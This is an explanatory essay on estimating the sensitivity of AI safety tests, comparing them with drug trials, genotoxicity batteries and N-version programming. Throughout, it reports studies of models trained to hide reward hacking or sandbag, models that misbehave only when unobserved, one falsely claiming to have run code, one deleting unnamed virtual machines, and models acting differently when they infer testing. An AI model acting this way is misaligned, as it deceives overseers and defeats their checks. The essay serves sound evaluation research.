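| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 15% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25% |

A test whose sensitivity nobody has estimated could belong in any of these rows.

### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, as defined in FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does.

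The problem is most serious in non-inferiority trials, which compare a new drug with an established one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. If a trial cannot detect differences, a useless drug will appear "no worse" than a good one. Safety tests have the same weakness, because a pass also means that no problem was found.

In practice, well-controlled trials for depression, anxiety, angina, seasonal allergies and other conditions often fail to show that standard drugs beat a placebo, although many other trials leave no doubt that those drugs work. According to the guideline, a finding of non-inferiority in such fields may provide no information about whether the new drug works.

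One remedy is a trial in which one group of patients receives the new drug, another an established drug and a third a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect a working drug, so a poor result for the new drug is evidence against that drug. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial provides no evidence about whether the new one works. The company could copy this design by mixing runs of the known-hazardous agent with runs of the candidate and not telling the graders which is which.

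Without a placebo group, researchers have to rely on a record of similar trials that regularly detected real effects, and on evidence that they ran the present trial properly. The record applies only if the earlier trials had the same design and similar patients, doses and measurements. By the same reasoning, a developer that rewrites its test prompts or replaces its grader can no longer use the faults that the old version caught as evidence that the new one can find faults.

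The FDA also points out a difference in incentives. Researchers who hope to find a difference between treatments have a strong incentive to run a careful trial, because patients who skip their pills or never had the disease make an effective drug look useless. In a non-inferiority trial, the same mistakes can help the new drug pass. A developer hoping to pass a safety test is in a similar position to researchers running a non-inferiority trial, because crashed runs, broken tools and lenient graders all make a pass more likely, even if everyone involved is honest.

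### Positive controls and planted faults

The known-hazardous agent is a positive control, and its hazard must be about as hard to detect as the one the company is worried about. An agent that deletes data in 10% of situations would fail a test of 130 trials almost every time. The company would measure a sensitivity of nearly 100% but learn nothing about the test's ability to catch an agent that deletes data in 1% of situations.

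Estimating the sensitivity precisely also takes many runs. If the company runs the whole test 20 times on the hazardous agent and the agent fails 12 times, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%. The probability of the hazard after a pass could then be about 5% to 14%. With the same failure rate over 200 runs, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%, but this would take 26,000 trials.

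AI researchers often create positive controls by training a fault into a model. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. That is a sensitivity of 75%, but with only four teams, the 95% interval runs from 19% to above 99%.

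The exercise also did not measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. Its testers, based at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI, received five models, two of which concealed some of their ability in tests. Before they could train the models, the testers identified one of the concealing models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. An investigation that flags nearly every model may catch many hazardous ones, but its verdicts do little to distinguish them from harmless ones.

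AuditBench makes this kind of exercise repeatable. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A language model acting as an automated investigator questions each model and submits ten guesses about what is wrong with it, succeeding if any guess is right. Since wrong guesses are not penalised and every model has a planted behaviour, the success rate is a generous estimate of sensitivity.

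Success varied greatly between behaviours. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Success also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools tried, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. At these success rates, if the investigator never flagged a safe system, a pass would lower a 20% probability of a hazard to 11% in the easier case and only to 16% in the harder one.

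Positive controls need checking too. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened smaller models from the AuditBench collection for how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour, and kept seven for use in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. If the training did not produce the fault, a test that finds nothing is correct, and counting the result as a miss makes the test look worse than it is. The company should therefore see its known-hazardous agent delete the wrong files before using it to judge a test.

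### Comparison with a stronger test

A tester without a positive control can run a stronger test, usually one that takes more resources, on the same systems and see what the ordinary test missed. Kane and colleagues propose one such test, in which they train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but adjust only a small fraction of its parameters, the numbers that training changes. A model that already behaves this way in some hidden context picks up the behaviour with less training or fewer adjustable parameters than a model without the tendency.

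One experiment compared tests on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers, and the other behaved well throughout. Ten prompting attacks failed to tell the two models in each pair apart, even with 100 responses from every model to each attack. Limited training with 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs.

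The method also detected a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this with their own test prompts, although another group had used a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it. After training with 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model showed the fault at 64% of the level it reached with full training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found.

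This test still requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it. Kane and colleagues also say they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Even a good comparison tends to overstate the ordinary test's sensitivity. If the stronger test finds ten hazardous systems and the ordinary test caught six of them, the ordinary test appears to have a sensitivity of 60%, but the count leaves out any hazardous system that both tests missed.

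Testers make a worse error when they investigate only the systems that fail. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents, of which 200 are hazardous, and its test has a sensitivity of 60%. Of the hazardous agents, 120 fail and 80 pass, along with all 800 safe ones. If the company investigates only the 120 failures, it confirms 120 hazards, all caught by the test, so the sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Statisticians call this verification bias. Investigators can correct for it by also checking some of the agents that passed. A random tenth of the 880 that passed would contain about eight hazardous agents. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 80 missed hazards and the correct sensitivity of 120 out of 200.

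The same bias can affect an automatic grader. A developer who reviews only the answers it flags can find out how many flags are false alarms, but not how many bad answers it missed.

### Three reasons why an AI model passes

An AI model can pass a test because it lacks the ability to do the harmful thing, has the ability but declines to use it, or was not tested hard enough to bring the behaviour out. The invented agent might be unable to delete a protected folder, or it might be able to but leave other people's files alone. Or the test might have given it so much disk space that it had no reason to delete anything.

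It matters which explanation is true, because each leaves a different risk. A model that lacked the ability can gain it when someone gives it better tools, and one that refused can comply when a user finds a persuasive argument. If the testing was too weak, there may never have been any protection.

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review from CeSIA, separates tests of capability, which push a model to its limit, from tests of propensity, which record what it tends to do by default. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should therefore not count a refusal as a failed attempt.

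Testing a model before and after its developer adds safeguards is one way to tell inability from refusal. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes four combinations of results.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Advice of Bowen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Likely safe, even if anyone can download the model |
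| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Perhaps safe now, but improve the safeguards before building a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Perhaps safe as an online service with restrictions, but keep the model itself from leaking |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Do not release until the safeguards are stronger |

If a developer publishes only the result with safeguards, readers cannot tell whether the model belongs in the first row or the third. The models in both rows refuse, but only the one in the third row becomes dangerous when someone gets past the refusals.

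Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% right. They measured willingness with 39 openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o answered about half of these, and o1 answered between 10% and 15%. If the threshold for dangerous ability is 60% accuracy, o1 belongs in the third row and GPT-4o in the fourth. If it is 80%, neither model's ability counts as dangerous. The classification therefore depends on the chosen threshold and on whether a chemistry quiz is a good measure of the ability to cause harm.

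Some evidence suggests that refusals hide more dangerous capability in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that removing safeguards made a bigger difference to dangerous capability as model size increased in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This measure also relied on harmless questions, and two families are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Harmless twins of risky tasks

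An incompetent agent can look safe because it never gets far enough to do damage. To account for this, *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless one that requires the same kind of work. In one pair, for example, the agent has to merge code. A required check is failing in the risky task but passes in the harmless one, so there the agent can simply merge.

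The agent attempts each task and each twin four times. A risky task counts towards the agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin on all four attempts. One harmful run out of four marks the task as unsafe. Programs check files, databases and server records for harm, so the verdict does not depend on what the agent reports.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. The twins change the score much more for a weak model. Qwen3.5-4B in the same software completed only 110 of the 212 twins and caused harm on 105 of the 110 matching risky tasks, or 95.5%. If it had failed harmlessly at the other 102 risky tasks, counting all 212 would have given a harm rate of 49.5%, making the model look about twice as safe only because it was less capable.

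Competence does not explain all the differences. GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the twins in each of two harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and instructions, but its harm rate was 28.4% in the simple Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. A tester who used only Mini-SWE-agent would have missed most of the harm that GLM-5.3 could do.

Feng and colleagues also used a positive control when constructing their tasks. They ran each pair on Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for a run in which the model did harm on the risky task and succeeded on the twin. Such a run would show that the trap could work and that the job was possible. After every run, including the harmless ones, they compared the agent's actions with the program's verdict, which guards against verification bias. But a trap that catches a small model may not catch a stronger one with the same hazard.

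An agent may fail a twin because it refuses a harmless request, and the benchmark does not distinguish refusal from inability. A very cautious agent could therefore drop out of many comparisons, and its safety score would depend only on the remaining tasks.

For the invented agent, each trial could have a matching version in which every file in the folder is safe to delete. If the agent can complete only 91 of the 130 matching versions, the company should count only 91 trials. This is one way the sensitivity could fall from 73% to 60%.

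### Whether tests can set an upper bound on ability

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model fails to break into a computer during a test, someone may later get it to succeed with more training, a new way of prompting, or better scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan and use tools. Testers have no principled way to know whether they have brought out everything the model can do. A model that is only partly competent at each step of a dangerous task may also pick up the missing skills from material it reads while working, so failing each step separately does not rule out completing the whole task.

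Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With scaffolding from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart took these figures from other groups, but in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues measured both conditions themselves. With ordinary conversation, their investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When they added a tool in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, the same investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs on the same target models. Giving the investigator this technique without the helper did not improve its results, partly because it often did not use the technique.

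The usual response is to try hard to find the hazard and then leave a safety margin. Bowen and colleagues accept that test results are lower bounds and advise policymakers to keep conservative safety margins. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend testing both at the level where an ability becomes dangerous and within some margin of it, so that testers notice when a model is getting close.

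The size of the margin should depend on how much the score might rise with better elicitation. In AuditBench, success rose by a factor of 1.6, but for GPT-4 Turbo even the first-attempt score rose by a factor of 14. A margin large enough for the second case would hold back many harmless models. A developer should at least state which improvements it has allowed for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for mentioning a "safety buffer" without enough detail about how the developer chose it.

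Reaching a plateau does not settle the question either. On the hardest AuditBench models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Perhaps little more could be found, or perhaps nobody has invented the right tool. The researchers knew that the investigator was missing something because every model had a planted behaviour, but they would not have known this with a real model.

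Taylor and colleagues provide the best support for the reply. Prompting did not reliably bring out the ability their models were concealing, but training on a single correct answer to a test question always did. This is strong elicitation backed by positive controls. But this training requires a correct answer, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply one for a kind of attack that no human has yet discovered.

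Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed attempt to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks it. The failure becomes strong evidence if the same effort nearly always succeeds with similar models known to have the ability. Testers can then put a practical bound on the model's ability, though not a guaranteed one.

Such a bound is easiest to defend when the hazard is misuse by people. Testers only have to be better than the likely attackers at bringing out the model's abilities, and they can have advantages such as permission to train the model and access to a version without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that current testing is good enough and warn that the advantage disappears if the model leaks. The bound is much harder to defend when the hazard is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities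 that its testers never found.

### Whether a planted hazard resembles a natural one

These sensitivity estimates apply to real hazards only if the controls resemble those hazards. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to investigate because they trained each behaviour in directly. Such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out.

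Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to hide its ability does not need to reason about doing so, so testers have no incriminating reasoning to read. These models may also be unusually easy to restore to full performance. Testing on planted hazards can therefore underrate methods that read a model's reasoning and overrate methods that try to restore its performance.

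Testers can reduce this uncertainty by planting the same hazard by several methods and using the lowest sensitivity they measure. They can also use natural cases, such as Qwen's false claims about running code, or an older model with a documented fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which removed virtual machines that its user had not named, could serve as a control for a test of destructive actions. But a newer model's mistakes may be rarer or less obvious, so catching Sol's fault would be encouraging but not conclusive.

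The company measured its 60% detection rate on an agent with a planted hazard. If the test would catch a natural hazard only half as often, a pass lowers the probability that the agent has the hazard from 20% to 15% instead of to 9%.

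## Combining the results of several tests

The 60% detection rate belongs to only one of the company's four tests. Suppose the company checks the other three in the same way and finds a sensitivity of 60% for each. An agent passes the battery only if it passes all four tests, so the battery misses a hazardous agent only if every test misses it. If the tests miss independently of one another, the individual chances multiply:

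chance that the battery misses the hazard = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

Here s₁ is the sensitivity of the first test, s₂ that of the second, and so on. If four tests each have a sensitivity of 60%, the result is 0.4^4, or 2.6%. Passing all four then lowers the probability of the hazard from 20% to 0.6%, whereas passing only one lowers it to 9%.

False alarms accumulate too. A safe agent has always passed so far, but suppose that each test passes only 95% of safe agents and that the false alarms are independent. If c₁ is the specificity of the first test, and so on, then

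chance that a safe agent passes the battery = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

If four independent tests each have a specificity of 95%, and an agent must pass all four, then 0.95^4, or 81.5%, of safe agents pass and 18.5% fail. With twenty such tests, 64% of safe agents would fail. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each of the four tests would need a specificity of 98.7%.

These false alarms only slightly weaken the evidence from a pass. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.026 to 0.031, and the probability of the hazard after a pass rises from 0.6% to 0.8%. The main problem is that nearly one safe agent in five fails, which gives a company an incentive to relax the rule. The table compares some ways to relax it.

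| Pass rule | Hazardous agents that pass | Safe agents that fail | Probability of the hazard after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failed tests | 2.6% | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| Rerun each failed test once and count only a second failure | 16.8% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Allow one failed test | 17.9% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Allow two failed tests | 52.5% | 0.05% | 11.6% |

Rerunning failed tests here lets through more than six times as many hazardous agents as the strict rule does, even though it resembles ordinary laboratory care. The company would do better to keep the strict rule and look at what the agent did in each failed trial. If the log shows that the agent deleted a colleague's files, passing a rerun does not cancel that evidence.

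### Misses with a common cause

The 2.6% figure assumes that the tests miss hazardous agents independently. Suppose all four use the same grader, which compares the files on the agent's own disk before and after each trial. An agent that wrongly deletes files only on a shared network drive will pass all four tests. Suppose also that 10% of hazardous agents behave this way, and that each test catches two thirds of the rest.

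Each test still has a sensitivity of 60%, so the company would notice nothing odd if it checked the tests one at a time. But the battery now misses

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^4 = 11%

of hazardous agents, and the probability of the hazard after a pass is 2.7%. Adding more tests with the same grader cannot bring it below 2.4%, because the agents that delete from the network drive would pass all of those as well. This is a common-cause miss, meaning that several tests fail to detect a hazard for the same reason. Similar trials within one test weaken its result in much the same way.

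The battery's sensitivity depends on whether the four tests miss the same hazardous agents, as well as on the sensitivity of each test. If every hazardous agent that passes one test fails another, the battery misses none. If all four tests miss the same agents, the battery misses 40% of hazardous agents, three of the tests are redundant, and a pass lowers the probability of the hazard only to 9%.

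To find out where its battery lies between these extremes, the company has to put the same hazardous agents through all four tests. As with a single test, a precise estimate takes many runs. If nobody thought of network drives when creating the hazardous agents, the results will make the battery look better than it is.

### The standard battery for damage to genes

Drug developers use a battery of tests to find out whether a new drug damages genes, since such damage can lead to cancer. The international guideline ICH S2(R1), adopted in 2011, offers two versions of this battery. One combines a test for mutations in bacteria, a test for genetic damage in mammalian cells grown in a dish, and a test for chromosome damage in live rodents.

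The Ames test uses bacteria that cannot grow without a particular nutrient. Certain mutations let them grow without it, so if many more colonies than usual appear after exposure to a chemical, the chemical probably causes mutations. But the test does not reliably show whether a chemical breaks mammalian chromosomes, so the battery also includes tests on mammalian cells. According to the guideline, no single test can detect every kind of genetic damage relevant to tumours.

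The battery's designers also had to consider that two tests might miss a chemical for the same reason. Some chemicals do damage only after the body has converted them into something else, and neither bacteria nor most cells in a dish can carry out the conversion. Laboratories therefore add an extract of rat liver to both the bacterial test and the cell test. A chemical that needs a reaction missing from the extract could still pass both, and the test in live animals helps to catch such chemicals.

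Kirkland, Aardema and colleagues (2005) measured how well such batteries work in *Evaluation of the ability of a battery of three in vitro genotoxicity tests to discriminate rodent carcinogens and non-carcinogens*. They collected published results for more than 700 chemicals that researchers had also tested for cancer in rats or mice. Their battery combined the Ames test with a mutation test in mouse lymphoma cells and one of two tests for chromosome damage. None of these tests uses live animals. A chemical fails a test if the test detects genetic damage.

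| Test | Carcinogens that fail (sensitivity) | Non-carcinogens that pass (specificity) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ames | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Mouse lymphoma | 73.1% | 39.0% |
| Chromosome aberration | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Micronucleus | 78.7% | 30.8% |

Combining the tests greatly increased sensitivity. Of 206 carcinogens given all three tests, only 19 passed every one, so the battery detected 91%. But specificity fell sharply, with 75% to 95% of non-carcinogens failing at least one test.

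If the tests had missed carcinogens independently, the sensitivities in the table imply that five to eight of the 206 would have passed all three, but 19 did. This comparison is rough because the sensitivities come from larger and partly different sets of chemicals. Kirkland and colleagues could explain most of the excess. Many of the 19 cause cancer without damaging genes directly. Some act like hormones, for example, and others make the liver produce more enzymes. A fourth test for gene damage would probably have missed these chemicals too.

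Some of these routes may lead to cancer in rodents but not in people, so the battery may miss a smaller share of the chemicals that endanger patients than of those that cause cancer in rodents. To catch the carcinogens the battery misses, regulators use studies in which researchers dose rodents for most of their lives and count the tumours, whatever their cause.

A pass on the whole battery was also weaker evidence than one might expect from its 91% sensitivity. Kirkland and colleagues estimated that non-carcinogens passed all three tests a little more than twice as often as carcinogens did, which gives a likelihood ratio slightly below 0.5. For the Ames test alone, the figures in the table give 0.56. If a chemical had a 20% chance of being a carcinogen before testing, a pass on the Ames test would lower this to about 12%, and a pass on all three tests to about 11%. The two extra tests catch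 many more carcinogens, but so few non-carcinogens pass them that passing all three is only slightly stronger evidence than passing the Ames test alone.

To reduce the false alarms, the 2011 guideline cut the highest recommended concentration for tests on mammalian cells to a tenth of the earlier limit. Its second version of the battery replaces those tests with more extensive testing in animals. When a drug fails a test, developers also investigate whether the damage would occur in a living body, rather than abandoning the drug at once.

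### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The company might hope to get independent tests by asking four teams to write them without consulting one another. Software engineers likewise once expected independent failures from N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on each answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for determining from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The sets differed so that they would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson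 then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, we would expect about 126 such cases, given the programs' individual failure rates. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when we would expect fewer than one. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

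Versions written at different universities still failed in the same cases. One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed in all 323 of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once.

Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame either. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs.

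Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Compilers and ordinary testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. A company that repairs every fault its tests reveal may similarly be left with the faults that all its tests tend to miss.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already put the idea of harder places into a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Applied to tests, it supposes that some hazardous systems are harder to catch than others, and that independent teams write two tests of the same general kind. Then

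chance that both tests miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across hazardous systems

In the company's case, every test misses the network-drive agents and a third of the others. The average miss rate is 40%, and its variance across hazardous agents is 4%. Two tests together therefore miss 20% of hazardous agents, which is the square of the average (16%) plus the variance. Unless all hazardous systems are equally hard to catch, the variance is positive, and two tests whose authors never met will still miss more together than they would if their misses were independent.

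Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions written by deliberately different methods. In the extended model, a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. If the systems that are hard for one test are easy for the other, the pair does better than two independent tests would. A company therefore gains more by giving its teams different methods than by keeping the teams separate.

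The experiment was limited to one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some of the critics had misdescribed the work. Knight and Leveson claimed only that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

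Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. The same is true of safety tests. But even the students in Virginia and California made the same mistakes, and four tests from one model are likely to share more blind spots than four tests from different people.

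### When varied evidence is stronger

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used a simple model to show that varied evidence does not always support a hypothesis better than repeated evidence of one kind, although philosophers of science have long held that it does.

In the model, an instrument is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random, and nobody knows which. Someone receives two favourable reports, either from the same instrument or from two different ones. Using two instruments offers protection if one of them is unreliable. But getting the same report twice from one instrument is also evidence that it works, because an unreliable instrument is less likely to repeat its answer than a reliable one.

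In the simplest version, the repeated report is stronger evidence if

(1 − ρ) × (1 − a) > 1/2

where ρ is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives the favourable report. Both factors have to exceed a half. So repetition is better only if the instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable, and only for a report that an unreliable instrument gives less than half the time.

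This condition separates passes from failures. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable test passes 90% of agents at random, whether or not they are hazardous. Starting from a 20% probability of the hazard, the model gives these results:

| Results | Probability of the hazard, same test twice | Probability of the hazard, two different tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two passes | 14% | 10% |
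| Two failures | 92% | 87% |

After an agent passes a safety test, the company should use a different test next, because a broken safety test usually produces a pass. Repeating the same test is better for confirming a hazard after an unexpected failure.

François Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction rather than random. He showed that varied evidence is again stronger when sources are biased this way, although exceptions return when they are only partly independent. The company's grader is biased in this sense because it never detects a deletion on the network drive. If an unreliable test passes every agent, a first pass lowers the probability of the hazard from 20% to 15%, and nine more passes on the same test leave it at 15%. One pass on a second test then lowers it to 11%.

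In both models, the analyst must already know which tests count as different. The company could write one test about tidying folders and another about merging code, and both would still use the grader that ignores the network drive.

### Choosing the next test

Jonah Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes a more useful definition of variety. A new test adds variety to the evidence if we would expect one result under the favoured hypothesis and a different result under a rival explanation that the old evidence left open.

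Schupbach illustrates this with Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown first studied it in particles from pollen grains, and one explanation was that the particles were alive. Brown also examined powdered glass and rock, which jittered too, so life could not be the cause. Looking at more kinds of pollen could not have ruled out that explanation.

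For a safety battery, the favoured hypothesis is that the system passed because it lacks the hazard. The rivals are the ways in which a hazardous system could have passed. This gives a rule for choosing the next test:

1. List the ways in which a hazardous system could have passed every test so far, and estimate how probable each now is.
2. For each candidate test, estimate the chance that it would fail the system if that explanation were true.
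3. Multiply the two numbers for each explanation and add up the products. The total is the probability that the candidate test will expose a hazard that the battery missed.
4. Choose the test with the highest total for its cost, counting false alarms as part of the cost.

After four passes, the company's agent has a 2.7% probability of being hazardous. Of this, 2.4 percentage points come from the possibility that it deletes files only on the network drive, and 0.3 points from the possibility that it is an ordinary hazardous agent that passed all four tests by chance. A fifth test of the same kind could expose only the ordinary hazardous agent, and would do so two thirds of the time, so it has about a 0.2% chance of exposing the hazard. Suppose a new test inspects only the network drive and catches 60% of the agents that delete files there. It has a 1.5% chance of exposing the hazard, about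 eight times as high. A pass on it would lower the probability of the hazard to 1.3%, compared with 2.5% for another test of the old kind.

The best choice changes as passes accumulate. The table shows what share of all hazardous agents each option would newly catch.

| Tests already passed | Another test of the same kind | The network-drive test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
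| 2 | 6.7% | 6% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 6% |

At first, passing another test of the same kind lowers the probability of the hazard much more than passing the network-drive test, because 90% of hazardous agents delete files where the old grader checks. A company that insisted on variety from the beginning would therefore waste its second test. By the fourth test, the network-drive test is better. Passing three tests of the old kind and then the network-drive test would leave a 1.8% probability of the hazard, compared with 2.7% after passing four of the old kind.

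Under this rule, many changes that make tests look more varied add nothing. New folder names, a different programming language or a politer request are useful only if someone can describe a hazardous agent that would pass the old version of the test and fail the new one.

Kaur describes a rival explanation that can affect every test in a battery. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits how much evidence the tests can provide together, even if each would be strong evidence on its own. Tests on new subjects would not help, because the model would apply the same strategy to them. Where this explanation is plausible, a test that addresses it should usually come before another test of the model's skills.

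The rule depends on the list of explanations, and testers cannot list explanations that have not occurred to them. They can set aside some probability for an unknown explanation, but they cannot then answer step 2, because they don't know which test would detect it. The company's estimate of 10% for network-drive agents has the same weakness, because the company could make it only after someone had noticed what the grader ignored.

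### Passing every test compared with a good average

Public safety rankings often average a system's test results instead of requiring it to pass every test, which can let a system with a serious fault pass. Suppose the company accepted any agent that avoided wrongful deletions in at least 99% of all 520 trials. An agent with no wrongful deletions in three tests and five in the fourth would score 99.04% and pass, even though it wrongly deleted something in one of every 26 trials on the kind of task in the fourth test.

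*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which combines five evaluations of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests.

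Suppose a combined score gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones then scores 91. So does a model that refuses 90% and answers 93%. The second model complies with ten times as many harmful requests, but its higher helpfulness score offsets this in the combined score. Someone choosing a general assistant might reasonably accept that trade-off, but someone judging whether the model will help a person make a weapon should look only at the refusals.

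The index also deliberately omits bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context, and covers harms that nearly everyone condemns. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs models with downloadable weights locally, without safety classifiers (programs that screen requests or answers). This shows what a determined attacker could get from each, but a difference in score between the two kinds of model may come partly from the screening.

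The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, reports its 17 benchmarks separately. The rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen include 18.6% for reward hacking, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulating users' choices). The average of these three rates is 22.1%, but a developer of a shopping assistant would learn much more from the dark patterns rate alone.

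Rankings also change with the test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 62.8%. A single safety score for each developer would hide differences this large.

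Even a figure for a single behavior can be an average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a mean reward-hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate would be the same whether the model cheated in one run out of 125 in every scenario, or in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem.

Gray Swan's figures for chemical and biological misuse measure the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the figure for one attempt is still a poor guide to a persistent attacker's chance of success.

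Seventeen benchmarks provide fewer than 17 independent pieces of evidence. The chemical and biological tests, for example, both use jailbreak attacks in one or several turns. The tracker's front page gives results on both tests for three recent models, which rank in the same order on each, with GPT-6.2 Astra best, GPT-6.2 Sol next and Gemini 4 Neon last. Three models are too few to prove much, but the matching order is what one would expect if both tests mainly measure resistance to jailbreaks.

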